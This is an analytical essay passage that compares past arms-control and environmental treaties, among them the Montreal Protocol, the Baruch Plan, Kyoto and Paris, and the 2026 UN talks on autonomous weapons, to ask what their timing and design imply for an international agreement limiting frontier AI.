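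Governments had prepared for the Montreal Protocol in 1985 by signing the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but didn't limit any chemicals. The protocol then required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members could tighten these cuts by a two-thirds vote if the majority accounted for at least half of all members' consumption of the chemicals. The tighter cuts would bind every member, including those that had voted against them, without another round of ratification. In 1990 members agreed to phase out the CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

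Alexander Thompson's *Rational design in motion* (2010) helps explain why this worked. Some uncertainty affects every member of a treaty, such as how dangerous a chemical is, and states then need a way to change the rules for the whole group. Other uncertainty affects particular members, such as whether a country will suffer a recession, and those members need permission to depart from the rules for a while. The Montreal vote suited the uncertainty about CFCs because new evidence gave everyone the same reason to tighten the cuts, and a general escape clause would only have weakened the protocol.

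Negotiators also had considerable luck. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, expected to sell substitutes. Much refrigeration equipment depended on the gases, but its owners could replace it gradually. The American government estimated that the benefits to its own citizens would far exceed the cost. Britain and France were more reluctant, but they didn't have to give up a technology that might decide the balance of power.

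*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI improves fast and exponentially. Spending two years on research before setting any limits did little harm to the ozone layer. A similar delay with AI could last for the whole period in which a limit would be useful. A rule that lets a majority tighten limits would suit AI well, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting a vote it could lose.

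### The offer of 1946

The United States tried to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons when it was the only country that had them. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for a UN authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working, and no country could veto punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first and set up controls later.

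Each proposal required one side to trust the other during the most dangerous period. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have admitted inspectors and stopped their own work while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories. Baruch offered to move in stages, which might have reduced the risk, but he gave no dates.

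Everyone knew what the atomic bomb could do and who had it, and this was a larger obstacle than the money already spent. The United States had put about $2 billion into building the bomb, but it had fewer than ten and said it was willing to hand them over. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

An earlier approach might have had a better chance. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the atomic bomb before it was ready, but they refused. Stalin already knew much about it from his spies and might not have trusted the two leaders anyway. Still, Bohr understood that an offer to share control would mean less once the United States had built the bomb. A country that waits for a decisive lead before seeking a deal on AI should expect its rival to see the offer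 much as Stalin saw Baruch's.

### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 came late compared with the treaties on Antarctica and space. Power stations, cars and factories already ran on fossil fuels, and governments knew roughly who would pay for cuts. They knew much less about how bad climate change would be or how cheaply they could prevent it. The protocol therefore let industrial countries buy emission cuts from one another and set their first limits for only five years.

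Thompson finds that uncertainty explains this flexible design well, but not the changes that followed. After 1997 governments loosened the rules mainly to protect their own interests, and those with more bargaining power got more of what they wanted. A clause that helps states adapt to new evidence can therefore also let them avoid costs they had already foreseen.

The conditions for entry into force gave some countries exceptional power. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 members, including enough industrial countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, which had 36% of those emissions, refused to join, the others couldn't reach 55% without Russia, which had 17%. Russia won a more generous allowance for its forests and European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization before it ratified in 2004.

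The second set of limits went worse. Canada left the protocol, and Japan and Russia refused new targets. The amendment setting the new targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

Governments changed their approach in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Each country chooses its own target and should submit a stronger one every five years, but it has no legal duty to meet that target. Almost every state joined, and the agreement took effect within a year, but the United States has since left twice. Only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new targets by September 2025, seven months after the deadline, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

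Between Kyoto and Paris, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 40%. China, which had no limit under Kyoto, built many coal-fired power stations that it still uses. This is consistent with Beccherle and Tirole's prediction that countries will pollute more while they wait for a binding deal. But China's economy was growing quickly and it had cheap coal, so it would probably have built most of these plants anyway.

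### Autonomous weapons

The longest talks so far on binding rules for a use of AI concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Not all of these weapons use AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict.

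Governments began discussing lethal autonomous weapons early, when the debate was mostly about future weapons. In 2013 they agreed to take up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already contained the ban on blinding lasers, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

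Autonomous weapons were starting to appear by the time of the December 2021 review conference. A UN panel had reported that an autonomous drone might already have attacked people in Libya. Switzerland's disarmament ambassador warned that technology could overtake the talks (FX Empire, *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*). The United States, Japan and other countries still blocked progress towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021).

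A group of government experts then spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. In early September 2026 it agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a list of elements for a future agreement, including human judgment and control, ways to reduce risks, and accountability. This was progress, since governments had disagreed for years about what they were discussing.

The experts reached consensus partly by removing language that some governments disliked. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, ethics, or whether people could predict and explain what a weapon does. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last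 minute.

#### What governments wanted

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) brought a proposal to negotiate binding rules to the November review conference. They wanted to finish within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a summary of The Guardian's reporting. About 100 states supported binding rules. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement.

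In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urges governments to act before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also warned that safeguards would become harder to establish the longer states waited.

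Russia was the most determined opponent. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that existing law already covers these weapons, that there was no convincing case for more restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control. The delegate also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

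The United States asked for more time. Its delegate said experts would need several years, more meetings and specialist subgroups to work out how the laws of war apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The United States later proposed a five-year timetable, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. India also wanted enough time for a fast-changing technology and warned against stigmatising it. Israel also opposed the plan for early binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

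The American argument has some merit, because an agreement on weapons nobody can define would be useless. But the experts had met for only ten days a year, and governments that needed more information could have held more meetings at any time since 2014. Austria's delegate argued that another round of discussion wouldn't resolve the remaining disputes, which suggests those disputes were about interests more than facts.

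Several other governments' positions were less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which also relays The Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred an agreement without legal force, while China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. Yet France had said in September that it could accept a mandate for negotiations, and HeadTopics reports that it tried in Geneva to win support for a mix of binding and voluntary rules. China's statement in September asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, and a government can safely sound open to a treaty when it expects someone else to block it.

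#### The night of 21 November

The conference opened on 16 November. Russia immediately objected to the presence of the European Union and campaign groups, which forced delegates to continue informally. Later in the week, Russia demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians were not negotiating in good faith, while the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

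On 21 November 2026, delegates at UN talks agreed to develop a pact on autonomous weapons. The mandate says "develop" because some delegates refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Experts will work on the pact in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 they will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

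Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Events in the war between Russia and Ukraine support his claim. Mother Jones reports that many drones there use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target. When the talks began, a ban would have required most armies to give up only a plan, but in 2028 it may require them to give up weapons they rely on in a war.

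The new mandate has a date, but Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026, and the next review conference isn't due until 2031. The extra two years will help only if governments learn something that changes their positions, or if those in favour of a protocol prepare to go ahead without the others.

Governments could leave the Geneva forum and negotiate a treaty through the UN General Assembly or in separate talks. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that governments can conclude a treaty in 15 months, which is about how long they took to negotiate the 2008 ban on cluster munitions after leaving the same forum. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. Treaties without the main military powers can also weaken when members feel threatened. In 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, and five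 European countries that border Russia gave notice that they would leave the ban on landmines.

A weapons treaty joined only by willing states could still protect some civilians and make the weapons less acceptable. A similar agreement on training frontier AI models would achieve much less without the leading countries. South Africa and India both warned against moving the weapons talks elsewhere, though South Africa wanted negotiations and India wanted more time.

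### How far the comparison goes

These cases are too few to show how much timing matters. The Antarctic Treaty came early, left every territorial claim intact and allowed inspections, so nobody can tell which of these made it last. Governments also tend to sign the treaties that require them to give up the least. If early agreements look successful, this may be because states agree early to give up things they don't much want, such as military bases in Antarctica or bombs in orbit.

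Thompson criticises studies that conclude that uncertainty about a problem caused a treaty's flexibility because both were present. Almost every problem is uncertain and almost every treaty has some flexibility, so the two will nearly always appear together. To show causation, researchers have to look at what governments said and offered during the talks. Even that evidence can mislead, because diplomats who want to delay have good reason to say that they need more information, as the weapons talks show.

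A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments don't have to wait for scientific certainty, and the Moon Agreement shows that they may reject a treaty even when nobody has begun to exploit the resources it covers. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a treaty can have almost universal support in principle and still fail to restrain one of its most important members. These cases don't establish how likely an AI treaty proposed next year would be to succeed.

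The treaties also took time. The table starts from the month in which governments opened formal talks or put forward a draft treaty.

| Treaty | Talks began | Text signed or adopted | Entered into force | Years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | June 1958 | December 1959 | June 1961 | 3.0 |
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | January 1967 | October 1967 | 1.3 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4.6 |
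| Permanent Intelsat agreement | February 1969 | August 1971 | February 1973 | 4.0 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5.7 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.1 |
| Ban on blinding lasers | February 1994 | October 1995 | July 1998 | 4.4 |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9.8 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4.9 |

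The median is 4.4 years. Even at the slower rate that the UN's scientific panel cites, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow about 190-fold in that time. Most of the earlier technologies changed much less while diplomats negotiated. The Outer Space Treaty suggests that two rivals can move quickly when both want a deal, although they had already agreed on most of its principles at the UN in 1963.

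AI is also worth far more to its owners than most of these technologies were. Nobody was earning money from Antarctic minerals or blinding lasers, and the makers of CFCs had other products to sell. Fossil fuels are the closest match in commercial value, and the climate talks are among the least successful of these cases. Nuclear weapons are closer in strategic importance, but governments owned them and could decide for themselves what to do with them. With AI, governments would have to restrain private companies that have promised their investors enormous growth, and no earlier treaty had to deal with both that problem and a race between two great powers.
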